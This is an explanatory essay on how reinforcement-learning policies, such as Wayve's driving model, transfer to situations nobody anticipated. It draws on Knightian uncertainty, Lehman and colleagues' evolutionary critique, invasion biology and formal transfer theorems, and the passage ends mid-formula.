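# Transfer of reinforcement-learning policies to situations nobody anticipated

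## Risk, unmeasurable uncertainty and learned policies

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the program observes into an action. This rule is usually a neural network. The people who train a policy choose the situations it practises on, or build the simulator that generates them, but once in use the policy will sooner or later encounter other situations. Researchers call the use of a policy in such situations transfer, or zero-shot transfer when the policy gets no further training there.

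Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, began taking its model from British roads to American ones in October 2024 (UKTN, 2025). EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model at first drove in the United States with no American training and did markedly worse than in Britain. After 100 hours of American driving data, its performance had improved fivefold (the magazine gives no unit), and after 500 hours, collected over eight weeks, it was close to its British level. Besides driving on the other side of the road, the model had to adapt to a country where drivers may turn right at a red light, take turns at four-way stops, and join freeways from short ramps.

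*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, January 2025) used the same journey in reverse, from the US to the UK, as an example of zero-shot transfer that seemed far too ambitious, although human drivers manage it on holiday with some discomfort. Such transfer has since come to seem less ambitious. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a single model driving under supervision in 90 cities on three continents without retraining. The company had no earlier data from 14% of those cities.

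### What the engineer does not know

Suppose an engineer in London has to judge, before the first American trip, how well the model will do. She can look up the traffic rules and find figures for rainfall and burst tyres, but her overall verdict on the move is a different kind of guess. The economist Frank Knight named this difference in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with an insurer's tables of house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique.

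Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer works out an estimate from the figures and feels more or less sure of it. But Knight held that it makes no sense to ask for the objective probability that the estimate is wrong, since there are too few similar cases to tabulate. The manufacturer therefore cannot turn such errors into a predictable annual cost, as an insurer with enough houses on the books can do with fires.

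Burst tyres are a risk in this sense. Wayve's first move to America was much more like the factory example. Knight allowed for every gradation between these extremes, and the 90 cities fall somewhere in between. After trials in that many cities, Wayve has something like a group of instances, from which it can estimate how often the model copes with an unfamiliar city. That frequency is some guide to how the model will do in a ninety-first city of the same sort, but a much weaker guide for a city where something has changed that none of the 90 contained.

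People now use "Knightian uncertainty" for two different situations: someone may know every possible event but not the probabilities, or may not know every possible event. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, point out that Knight never states whether a person facing uncertainty knows the list of possible events, though they think he implies that the person does. Knight does mention, almost as an afterthought, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as bad judgement.

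Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, devised the standard illustration of missing probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black. Most choose red. The same person then chooses between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Most choose black or yellow. Let b be the probability that the person assigns to black. Red has probability 1/3, so the first choice implies that b is less than 1/3. "Black or yellow" has probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" has probability 1 − b, so the second choice implies that b is greater than 1/3. No value of b fits both choices. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities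 from such choices, but insisted that the behaviour was deliberate and orderly. Several eminent theorists kept to their choices after reflection, including Leonard Savage, whose own axioms of rational choice they violated.

The engineer is in this position if she knows that some American drivers roll through four-way stops but has no idea how many. She can still train the model against many different rates of rolling stops, or use a decision rule that needs no probabilities.

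A decision-maker has much less to work with when her list of possibilities is incomplete. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*, and illustrate it with a conservationist who wants to rid Australia of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, by releasing a moth. Her table of possible states has one column for the moth eating the cactus and one for it not doing so, but none for the moth eating native plants and becoming a pest itself. Reasoning carefully about the two states she listed, or assigning them probabilities, will not reveal the missing one. The moth that Australia released in the 1920s did control the cactus, but some other imported predators caused harm. Limited awareness, in their sense, ranges from absent-mindedness to having no concept of the thing in question. People can often predict that they will be surprised, and even in which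 situations, without being able to predict what will surprise them.

Rarity is different from unmeasurable uncertainty. Barth and Schreft observe that calling something a hundred-year storm already places it in a probability distribution. Self-driving cars have mishandled traffic lights carried on a trailer and a drifting plastic bag, which Lehman and colleagues cite as mundane to any human driver. An engineer who had thought of the trailer could have estimated its frequency and trained for it.

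Some economists reject the distinction between risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Milton Friedman thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. This is coherent for Ellsberg's urn, though it misdescribes what most people choose. It helps less when the list of possible events is incomplete, because nobody can assign a probability to a specific event they haven't conceived of. An engineer training a self-driving car can reserve 2% for "something I have not thought of". That may persuade her to keep a human supervisor in the car, but she cannot build a training scenario from it.

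### Policies, returns and contexts

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a distribution p over starting states. For a car, the state might be the position and speed of everything nearby, the actions steering and braking, and the reward a score for progress without collisions. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything that bears on what happens next. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A real car has only camera images and other sensor readings, so its policy uses these observations in place of the full state, often with some memory of earlier ones.

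Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over an episode such as one trip. If episodes have no fixed end this total can grow without limit, and designers then usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts about 0.25% as much.

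So far, the policy has been trained and tested in a single environment. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted that much of the field's research evaluated policies in exactly the environment they were trained in. To describe transfer, they use a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context c, a group of settings that stays fixed during an episode and can affect anything except the available actions. In driving, the context would include the location, weather, time of day and destination. The designer trains the policy on one set of contexts, C_train, and aims for the highest expected return on another set, C_test, without training on it. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels the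 generator can produce.

This notation fits some kinds of ignorance better than others. If the engineer knows the probability p(c) of every context the car will meet, she faces risk. If she knows the contexts but not p(c), she is in the position of someone drawing from Ellsberg's urn. A context that nobody has listed is harder to represent, because C_train and C_test are both subsets of a larger set C that somebody has to specify. C can stand for whatever reality contains, and Kirk and colleagues come close to using it this way when they describe robots that move from simulation to the physical world. C then includes the unlisted context, but this definition provides no way to sample it. Lehman and colleagues make a similar complaint about the formalism as a whole.

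### Measuring the loss

The usual measure of what a policy loses in transfer is the generalisation gap:

gap(π) = average return of π on C_train − average return of π on C_test

In an invented example, a trip can earn up to 100 points. A policy trained in Britain averages 92 in London, 88 in Leeds and 84 in Cardiff, but 50 in Phoenix and 34 in Boston. If trips are equally common in each city within a country, the policy averages 88 in training and 42 in the test, a gap of 46. The table compares it with two other imaginary policies.

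| Policy | Training average | Test average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 42 | 46 |
| Cautious | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Never leaves the kerb | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A policy that never leaves the kerb is useless, yet it has no gap between its training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test average. Someone choosing between the ordinary and the cautious policy might reasonably give up two points in the test for performance that stays closer to its training level.

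The gap also depends on how the tester weights the contexts. If nine in ten American trips are in Phoenix, the ordinary policy's test average rises to 48.4 and its gap shrinks to 39.6, even though the policy is the same. A city that the tester leaves out has a weight of zero, so the gap doesn't reflect how badly the car would drive there.

### Grades of novelty

Test contexts can differ from training contexts in ways that a single number does not show. Suppose the British training data contain rain at 0, 2, 8 and 10 millimetres an hour. Rain at 5 millimetres calls for interpolation because the value is new but lies between familiar ones. Rain at 40 millimetres calls for extrapolation because it lies beyond anything in training, although the designer already knows that rainfall varies and can increase it in a simulator. A new kind of road user, such as the shared electric scooter when it first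 appeared in cities, is a qualitative novelty that the designer cannot produce by changing the rainfall or any other existing simulator setting.

These grades depend on how the situation is described. If a designer describes road users by mass, speed and width, the scooter might fall between the pedestrian and the bicycle, and a network may form a similar description internally without being designed to. Combinations are also hard to grade. A policy trained in heavy rain by day and on dry roads by night has had experience of both rain and darkness, but never together. Researchers call a situation "out-of-distribution" if the training process could not have produced it, or produced it so rarely that it was in effect absent. This includes every qualitative novelty and much extrapolation.

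Many driving and robot policies are trained partly or wholly by imitation. The network learns to reproduce what people did in recorded situations, with no reward to maximise. Imitation can also be combined with reinforcement learning. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes an early Wayve system that learned from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections, and the company's chief executive, Alex Kendall, described it as a breakthrough in reinforcement learning. The difference between the two methods matters little for transfer. Recordings of law-abiding London drivers contain no turns on a red light for the network to copy, and a simulator of London gives no reward for making one. Either way, the designer has to use a policy fitted to one collection of situations in another, and for this reason Lehman and colleagues extend much of their own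 analysis to learning from labelled examples.

### Testing for what nobody foresaw

American traffic was new to Wayve's model, but the people who sent it there knew that traffic well enough to check right turns on red and measure how the pass rate rose with each batch of data. Nobody can design such a test for a situation they have not anticipated. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, make the same point about forecasting: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

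No kind of evidence can fully show how a policy will transfer to situations nobody anticipated, though some kinds come closer than others. Arguments and theorems about transfer apply only to the environments their assumptions describe. In a laboratory experiment or a robot trial, the experimenter picks the disturbance. Competition organisers can test agents on a change that the agents' builders did not foresee, but the organisers still have to think of it. Statisticians can estimate the total probability of types of event that have not yet occurred, if the future resembles the record, but they cannot identify those types from the estimate. Driving on public roads comes closest, because no tester decides what happens there. Even so, an event becomes evidence only after it has happened, and by then a whole class of similar events is known to be possible, as Barth and Schreft note of financial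 crises.

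## The argument that reinforcement learning assumes the unforeseen away

Lehman and colleagues see little reason to expect that ordinary training will happen to prepare a policy for events nobody has anticipated. In their view, the mathematical problem that reinforcement learning solves leaves out unforeseen events, so a policy can solve it perfectly and still be unable to cope with them. They trace this to several assumptions that do little harm in a board game but more in a world that keeps changing. Researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions in some work, but usually by requiring the designer to quantify the possible changes in advance. For example, a designer who wants a car to cope with new kinds of road user may add random noise to the movements of the familiar kinds.

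### What the training problem leaves out

In the standard formulation, a policy trains and later works in the same unchanging environment. The objective therefore does not favour a policy that recognises red lights over one that brakes at a particular billboard beside them, if both earn the same return. The difference appears only when someone removes the billboard. Kirk and colleagues' contextual model drops this assumption by separating training contexts from test contexts. Lehman and colleagues object that it still does not represent the process by which new contexts arise, as when a company launches a scooter and other road users adjust to it. A designer can vary the training environment, but she has to guess which variations will matter, and training cannot make up for those she leaves out.

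Discounting makes the later consequences of an action count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a loss of 1,000 points two minutes from now weighs about 0.006 of a point today (1,000 × 0.99¹²⁰⁰). A delivery robot trained with this discount could learn to save a second now even if that leaves it with a flat battery later. Moving γ closer to 1 gives later consequences more weight, but it also makes returns vary more, slows training, and makes it harder to tell which of many thousands of earlier actions caused a late failure. Some algorithms maximise the average reward per step and so need no discount. The theory behind them often assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, which is false for a car that drives off a bridge.

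Training also usually consists of separate episodes that each start afresh. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a robot that finishes its task slightly faster by wearing out its motors. If each fast run uses up a thousandth of a motor's life, the robot will stop after a thousand runs in the real world, but a simulator that supplies a new motor for every episode never penalises the policy for the wear. Changes in other people's behaviour can also carry over from one trip to the next. If drivers learn that a driverless car always gives way, more of them may cut in front of it, and the policy will have helped to create traffic that it never trained in.

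Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest expected return, which is an average and ignores how widely outcomes vary. Lehman and colleagues compare two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average, one give or take 5 minutes and the other give or take 20. A passenger with a train to catch in 50 minutes would choose the first, but the two are equal by expected travel time. Maximizing an average also discourages spare capacity. An airliner that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly on every normal day, but extra fuel helps in many kinds of emergency, including some nobody has described. If the training flights contain no emergencies, the policy with the highest average return carries no reserve fuel.

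Some algorithms penalise variance or maximise the worst outcome instead of the average, but they account only for variation in the training environment. Lehman and colleagues suspect that these algorithms may encourage overconfidence and so leave a policy more exposed to any other variation, though they present no experiment on this. A child can learn to avoid a hot stove by touching it once, but a rare disaster in training may have little effect on a policy, because the updates from thousands of uneventful episodes can swamp the update from one crash.

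Training usually involves one agent, but a company may then install the same policy in a thousand cars. Suppose that each car has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one car fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If the failures have a common cause, such as rare weather that the policy cannot handle, all thousand cars may work for nearly three years and then fail together. Both cases have the same average number of failures and the same expected return for each car. But a thousand cars stalling at once disrupt a city much more than one stalling each day. San Francisco had this kind of disruption in December 2025, when many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped during a power cut.

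Some of this criticism applies to how people use the Markov decision process more than to the mathematics. The state can include motor wear, the date and the number of identical cars nearby, and an episode can last for a robot's whole working life. Designers leave these things out because they make simulation slower and learning harder. But designers can add only what they have thought of, so this flexibility doesn't help when a policy encounters something nobody anticipated, such as the first electric scooter.

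### The unknown mushroom

Neural networks often do well on inputs they have never seen, so a policy might cope with surprises even though its training problem contained none. Lehman and colleagues answer this argument with a thought experiment. An agent has to decide which mushrooms to eat, and in training its network has learned to tell edible ones from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. If each mushroom is a point on a chart of these two features, the network has in effect drawn a line between the edible points and the deadly ones. The agent then moves to a slightly different ecosystem, or a new variety evolves, and it finds an unknown mushroom that falls in the middle of the chart.

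The network will classify the new mushroom as either edible or deadly. Suppose that a meal earns 1 point, death loses 1,000, and the network estimates the chance of death at one in 10,000. Eating the mushroom then has an expected value of about 0.9 points (0.9999 − 0.1) and leaving it has a value of zero, so the agent eats it. But that estimate is based on the species in the training data, and the new mushroom is not one of them. If one in a hundred unfamiliar species is deadly, eating it has an expected value of about −9 points. Lehman and colleagues think that a rational agent would leave the mushroom alone because it is new and the possible loss is so great, even if it looks like a combination of edible species.

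This mushroom's measurements fall within the range of the training examples, so the agent only has to interpolate. Only someone who knows that the mushroom belongs to a new species would consider it qualitatively new. If it has exactly the same cap size and thickness as an edible mushroom, a policy that receives only those two features cannot treat them differently. The agent needs some other sign that the mushroom is unfamiliar, and some recognition systems are designed to detect objects from outside their training categories.

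An agent that detects novelty must still decide what to do about it, as Lehman and colleagues point out. Their example makes this look easier than it usually is, because a forager can nearly always walk away from a mushroom and lose little. But a car that detects an unfamiliar object on a motorway may hit the object if it carries on, and may be hit from behind if it brakes.

A designer could teach the forager caution by inventing thousands of mushroom species for it to practise on and making some deadly at random. This would probably work for mushrooms, because the designer has foreseen that there will be new ones. It would not prepare the forager for a poisonous berry if the designer had never thought of berries. Lehman and colleagues raise the same objection to meta-learning, in which a policy practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly.

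Large language models were already a difficult case for this argument when the paper appeared in January 2025, because people were using them for countless tasks that no developer had planned. The paper's explanation was that text from the whole internet covers so much that most requests fall somewhere between familiar ones. It cited invented references, "jailbreak" prompts that get around a model's safety training, and AI agents whose small errors accumulated over long chains of steps as evidence of a remaining weakness. It also suggested a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. That second model may fail to recognise a good answer of a kind it has never seen.

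Part of this argument is out of date. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, an agent will complete a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they must make far fewer errors than that or catch most of the ones they make. Lehman and colleagues expected such progress and called the failures of then-current models a moving target. They also left open whether models that have read about Knight's uncertainty might handle it better when prompted to. Their thesis is therefore hard to refute with language models, since a defender can always attribute a success to broad training data and a failure to the missing concept of the unforeseen.

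### One policy or many

The usual approach, which Lehman and colleagues call anticipate-and-train, is to collect or generate the situations the designer expects, train one policy on all of them, and deploy it. When the policy fails, engineers add the failure to the training data and train again. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with diversify-and-filter, their description of biological evolution. Many kinds of organism are alive at any time, each surviving in a different way, and unplanned events remove those that cannot cope. When a drought comes to a valley, some plants may already have deep roots and others may have seeds that can survive ten years without rain, even though nothing predicted the drought.

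Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four factors that work together. First, selection favours whatever persists, with no fixed time limit. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years before better-adapted predators, including early jawed fish, drove them into decline. Second, evolution keeps accumulating different solutions, so life as a whole never depends on one solution suiting future conditions. Third, organisms are part of one another's environment, so each new adaptation puts the organisms around it in a situation they have not met before. Fourth, the search is open-ended in that mutation can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones, a crude rule that can protect them from a predator their ancestors never met.

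The authors propose that researchers train many different policies that all perform the normal task well, then discard those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. They also suggest sorting the training data of competing language models by date, so that each model has to deal with cultural changes in the order they happened. They test neither idea in the paper. The authors do not recommend a return to ordinary evolutionary algorithms, most of which look for the best solution to a fixed problem and soon fill their populations with near-copies of it.

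The first proposal still depends on anticipation, because somebody has to think of the unusual test cases. Engineers could avoid this by selecting policies based on how they handle real events, but then the failures could harm people. Natural selection works through deaths and extinctions, and a car company cannot test forty driving policies on public roads and discard the ones that kill people.

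Diversity could still be useful on a smaller scale. If a company ran five policies across its fleet, each failing in different circumstances, an unforeseen event might stop a fifth of the cars instead of all of them. The company would have to validate five policies instead of one, and accept that some perform worse than the best one on an ordinary day. It would also need reason to believe that the five fail in different circumstances, which is hard to establish for circumstances nobody has listed.

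### Introduced species that died out

Lehman and colleagues cite invasive species such as the zebra mussel as part of their evidence that evolution is robust. This freshwater mussel is native to the Black and Caspian Sea region. Ships carried it to North America's Great Lakes in the 1980s, and it spread rapidly through waters its ancestors had never encountered. But the mussel is famous because it succeeded. Judging how well organisms transfer to new places also requires counting the species that arrived and died out.

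Invasion biologists have long used a rough estimate called the tens rule. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* summarises its original form, in which about a tenth of the organisms imported into Britain established self-sustaining populations, and about a tenth of those became pests. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, later combined 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for the 10% figure. On average, about 25% of non-native plants and invertebrates and about 50% of non-native vertebrates succeeded at each step of an invasion, such as establishing a population or spreading from it. Over two steps this comes to about 6% of plants and invertebrates and 25% of vertebrates, compared with 1% under the tens rule. Bird records agree with the vertebrate figure. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* cites a worldwide data set in which 744 of 1,466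 introductions, or 51%, failed to establish a population.

These success rates are probably too high, because people often fail to record introductions that come to nothing. *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff, 2012) showed that unrecorded failures had inflated the earlier estimates. Mark Williamson was one of the biologists who formulated the tens rule. Even native species often fail when they try to colonise new patches of habitat. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* found that they failed in about 80% of the cases it examined.

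Deliberate releases should leave a more complete record. Governments and growers have released foreign insects in Latin America for more than a century to control pests, and *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* (van Lenteren and Bueno, 2026) counted 387 such species in an international database. Of these, 128 (33%) became established. For insects and other agents released against weeds, the original British work gave a rate of 61%, which it attributed partly to the large numbers released. Specialists often choose such species because they have worked elsewhere, so they should do better than a random sample.

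The number released matters for other species too. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, a meta-analysis of plants and animals, found that the chance of establishment depended most on the number released when that number was between 10 and 100. A handful of animals can die out through bad luck or a shortage of mates, however well suited they are to the place, so low establishment rates understate how well some organisms are equipped for new surroundings. Some small groups do survive, such as the five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, whose descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades. A driving policy is not handicapped by small numbers, since a company can make as many copies as it likes.

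Successful invaders may also have moved less far from familiar conditions than they seem to have. In *Smaller climatic niche shifts in invasive than non-invasive alien ant species*, Bates, Ollier and Bertelsmeier (2020) compared the climates that 82 ant species occupy at home and abroad. They found that the invasive species had shifted less into new climates than the other introduced ants, the opposite of what they expected. Evidence on other groups is mixed, and *Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants depends on introduction history* attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. For an ant, moving to a familiar climate is more like taking a British driving policy to Ireland than to America, though the ant may still face unfamiliar predators and competitors.

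A success rate between a quarter and a half is still impressive for organisms that nobody prepared for the move, but it is hard to compare with the record of a learned policy. A founding population can lose most of its members and still count as established, whereas a driving policy that wrecked one car in ten would quickly be withdrawn. Establishment also takes generations, during which the animals learn and natural selection continues, so it is not strictly zero-shot transfer. Life as a whole has survived because it produces so many forms that most can fail. That record supports keeping several policies in reserve, but it gives a designer little reason to expect any one of them to work wherever she deploys it.

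### Probabilities for everything

A follower of Milton Friedman would reject the argument at an earlier stage, because in his view probabilities can represent all uncertainty. In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay traces this position to Frank Ramsey, who argued that anyone without a consistent set of personal probabilities can be exploited. Suppose a woman thinks £60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, and also for one that pays £100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets for £120 and pay out £100 whatever the weather. To avoid a certain loss, her two prices must add up to £100, as they would if she derived them from probabilities.

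Savage reached a similar conclusion without an argument about bookmakers. He proved that anyone whose choices obey certain consistency rules will choose as if she assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and a value to every outcome, and maximised expected value. In 1987 the economists LeRoy and Singell went further than Friedman and argued that Knight himself had assumed that people always act as if they have such probabilities.

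Kay replies that sensible people decline most bets and say that they don't know. This is a good answer for people, but a moving car cannot decline to bet. It must brake, steer or carry on, and each choice amounts to a bet on what the object ahead will do. In this respect the case for probabilities is stronger for machines than for people. A policy network also partly fits Friedman's description, because it will produce a probability for every action for any image it is shown.

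Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. If someone puts the chance of rain in Manchester at 1% every day and the chance of a dry day at 99%, Ramsey's bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from them, but it rains there far more often than they expect. Savage's theorem likewise guarantees only that a consistent chooser's probabilities fit together. Lehman and colleagues' complaint is about accuracy, because they see no theoretical reason to trust a network's outputs on inputs far from anything in its training.

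An engineer who reserves 2% for something she has not thought of is using what Bayesians, who treat learning as the revision of such probabilities in the light of evidence, call a catch-all hypothesis. If "something else" has probability ε, the hypotheses on the list share the remaining 1 − ε, and an unforeseen event contradicts nothing. A designer whose lists have often proved incomplete can choose a larger ε. The expected value of an action a is then

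value(a) = Σ pᵢ u(a, i) + ε u(a, other)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possibility on the list and u(a, i) is the value of taking action a if that possibility is the true one.

The difficulty lies in the last term. Suppose that a car earns 10 points for keeping its speed and 8 for slowing down, whichever of the listed possibilities is true, and that ε is 2%. The listed possibilities then contribute 9.80 points to keeping speed and 7.84 to slowing down. If "something else" would be equally bad for the car at either speed, the last terms cancel and the car behaves as if there were no catch-all. The car slows down only if, when something unlisted happens, slowing down would be more than 98 points better than keeping speed (1.96 ÷ 0.02). The designer cannot determine from the 2% figure whether that is so. Updating the probabilities raises a related problem, because Bayes's rule requires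 the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" implies no definite probability.

A Bayesian can answer that people do know something about surprises in general. Slowing down gives a driver more time to react to almost anything, and spare fuel helps in most emergencies in the air. Lehman and colleagues use the fuel example to show that some policies are less fragile than others, and Kay recommends redundancy and independent modules for the same reason. A designer who holds such views can fill in the last term roughly, and the catch-all will then make the car more cautious. How much more depends on her judgement of what surprises have in common, which can be wrong. For example, stopping may be the right response when one car meets a situation it can't interpret, but not when a thousand identical cars do so at a city's junctions.

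Kay's example of the coronavirus pandemic shows what general expectations of this kind can and cannot help people prepare for. In a book published in March 2020, he and Mervyn King wrote that people must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay thinks it makes no sense, however, to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Their warning was specific enough to justify spare hospital beds and stocks of masks, but too general to help design a vaccine.

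## What theorems say about when a policy will transfer

An engineer who reserves 2% for situations she has not thought of cannot train for them, but she can calculate the most they could cost her on average. Let ε be the share of trips that fall outside the training contexts once the car is in use. If the policy averages J_in on familiar trips and J_out on the others, then

average return in use = (1 − ε) J_in + ε J_out

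The unfamiliar trips lower the average by ε (J_in − J_out), which is at most ε times the range of possible returns. If a trip earns between 0 and 100 points and ε is 2%, the average falls by at most 2 points. If a trip that ends in a crash scores −10,000 points, the range is 10,100 and the average can fall by as much as 202 points, about twice what a perfect trip earns.

A policy can be optimal in almost every world and still do worse on average than random behaviour. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) proves this with an agent that can either "switch" or "stay" at each step. Staying earns nothing. Switching earns 1 point in a common world and loses c points in a rare one. If the rare world has a probability of 1% and c is 199, an agent that always switches averages −1 point a step (0.99 − 1.99). An agent that acts at random switches half as often, so it averages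 −0.5.

The ε bound holds for any environments, including ones nobody has listed, as long as returns have a lowest and a highest value. It is this general because it assumes the worst about every unfamiliar trip. But the engineer needs to know ε, and she can't get it from her training data, because recordings of London traffic look the same whether 1% or 20% of trips in Phoenix will involve something London never had. She can only estimate ε from records of the car in use, and only if future trips resemble the recorded ones.

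A strict count can also make ε very large. Nearly every test level in Procgen lies outside the 200 training levels, so ε is close to 1 and the bound does not rule out complete failure. Theorists have to assume some connection between the new contexts and the old ones to prove anything stronger.

### Uncertainty that remains after training

Ghosh and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs after training give some probability to the world it will face. They illustrate the consequences with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otters. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so it would do better to look through the windows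 unless it reads at least 95% of new maps correctly.

The map contains everything the robot needs, so the problem is technically fully observed. But a robot that has seen only a few maps cannot be sure how to read the next one, so the otters' location is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that limited training turns a fully observed problem into a partially observed one at test time, because the agent doesn't know which of the worlds that fit its training data it is in.

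The effect is easy to calculate in a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of a garment and guesses its name until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, after training, the agent assigns a new picture a probability of 0.5 of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.2 of being a dress. A policy that reacts only to the picture and always picks the most likely answer guesses "shirt". Half the time this is wrong, and the policy then keeps guessing "shirt" forever because the picture has not changed.

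| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest answer | 1 half the time, endless otherwise |
| Eliminate wrong answers, likeliest first | 1.7 |
| Guess at random with the best fixed odds | about 2.9 |
| Guess at random with equal odds | 3 |

Elimination takes an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 guesses, and no strategy does better. But it requires remembering earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent that can't do this should guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities it assigns to each answer. Here that means guessing "shirt" 42% of the time, "coat" 32% and "dress" 26%, which is barely better than guessing each equally often.

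They also ran the game with real pictures. A standard algorithm trained on 10,000 images learned to repeat its first answer however often it was wrong. One variant guessed at random after a first mistake, and another eliminated wrong answers. Both scored better than the standard algorithm on new images, but all three scored the same in training, so a designer looking only at training scores would have had no reason to prefer the variants.

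When an agent is uncertain which world it is in, its best action can be one that is not best in any of the possible worlds. Suppose that worlds A and B are equally likely, and that one manoeuvre earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, while another loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B. Each manoeuvre then averages −0.5 points. An agent that cannot remember what it has tried should do neither, although in each world one of the manoeuvres is better than doing nothing. A designer who trains the best policy for each possible world and then picks among their actions will therefore miss the option of doing nothing.

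These results apply to every world that the agent's beliefs allow, which can include a zoo or a picture that nobody has seen before. But if the garment is a glove, an agent whose beliefs cover only shirts, coats and dresses will rule out all three and have no guesses left.

### How alike the environments must be

Knowing what the best policy would do is little help if finding it takes too much training. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked how similar environments must be for a learner to efficiently find one policy that works in all of them.

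The simulation lemma, a classical result, covers the easiest case. Suppose two environments share their states and actions, the reward for any action differs between them by at most x, and the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most y. Over an episode of H steps, with total returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, any policy's returns in the two environments differ by at most H(x + y). In a 100-step episode where only the rewards differ, by at most 0.0001 a step, the returns differ by at most 0.01, so a policy trained in one environment will do almost as well in the other. If the rewards differ by 0.01 a step, the bound is 1, which is the full range of returns and so gives no useful guarantee.

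Malik and colleagues proved that training can be infeasible in this second case. They constructed a family of tree-shaped environments whose rewards differ by only about 1/H from one environment to another, where H is the number of decisions in an episode. A learner can easily solve any one of them, and a single policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. But to find a policy that does nearly as well across the family, a learner may have to try a number of paths that grows exponentially with H. With two actions available at each of 50 decisions, there are about 10¹⁵ paths.

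Malik and colleagues also found that training is feasible when the shared policy is close to optimal from every state, including states reached by mistake. The learner can then settle one decision at a time by averaging each action's estimated value over many sampled environments. For 50 decisions with two actions each, their formula requires about two million sampled environments per decision to come within 0.1 of the best return with 95% confidence, if the value estimates are exact and the shared policy is truly optimal. The proof also requires every action to have a deterministic result that is the same in all the environments, which they call very limiting in practice.

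Both results assume that the test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments and share their states and actions. They cover an unanticipated situation only if that distribution could have produced it. Malik and colleagues mention driving in countries with different traffic signs as a possible application, but only if someone supplies a way to translate each country's signs into a common meaning. A system usually has to learn that translation from data. Their impossibility result also concerns the worst case. It proves that similarity alone does not guarantee efficient transfer, but British and American roads may be a much easier family of environments than the trees in their proof.

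### When reality is one of the simulator's settings

A robot's designers choose the family of environments because they build the simulator. In domain randomisation, they randomly vary the simulator's settings, such as friction or an object's weight, during training so that the policy works across the whole range. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much worse such a policy can do in the real world than the best policy for that world. They assumed that training finds exactly the policy with the highest average return over all the settings.

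Their main assumption is that the real world is one of the simulator's settings, although nobody knows which. They also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other within D steps on average, if it acts well. For a simulator with M settings and an episode of H steps, the loss is then at most, up to a constant factor,

D √(M³ H log(MH))

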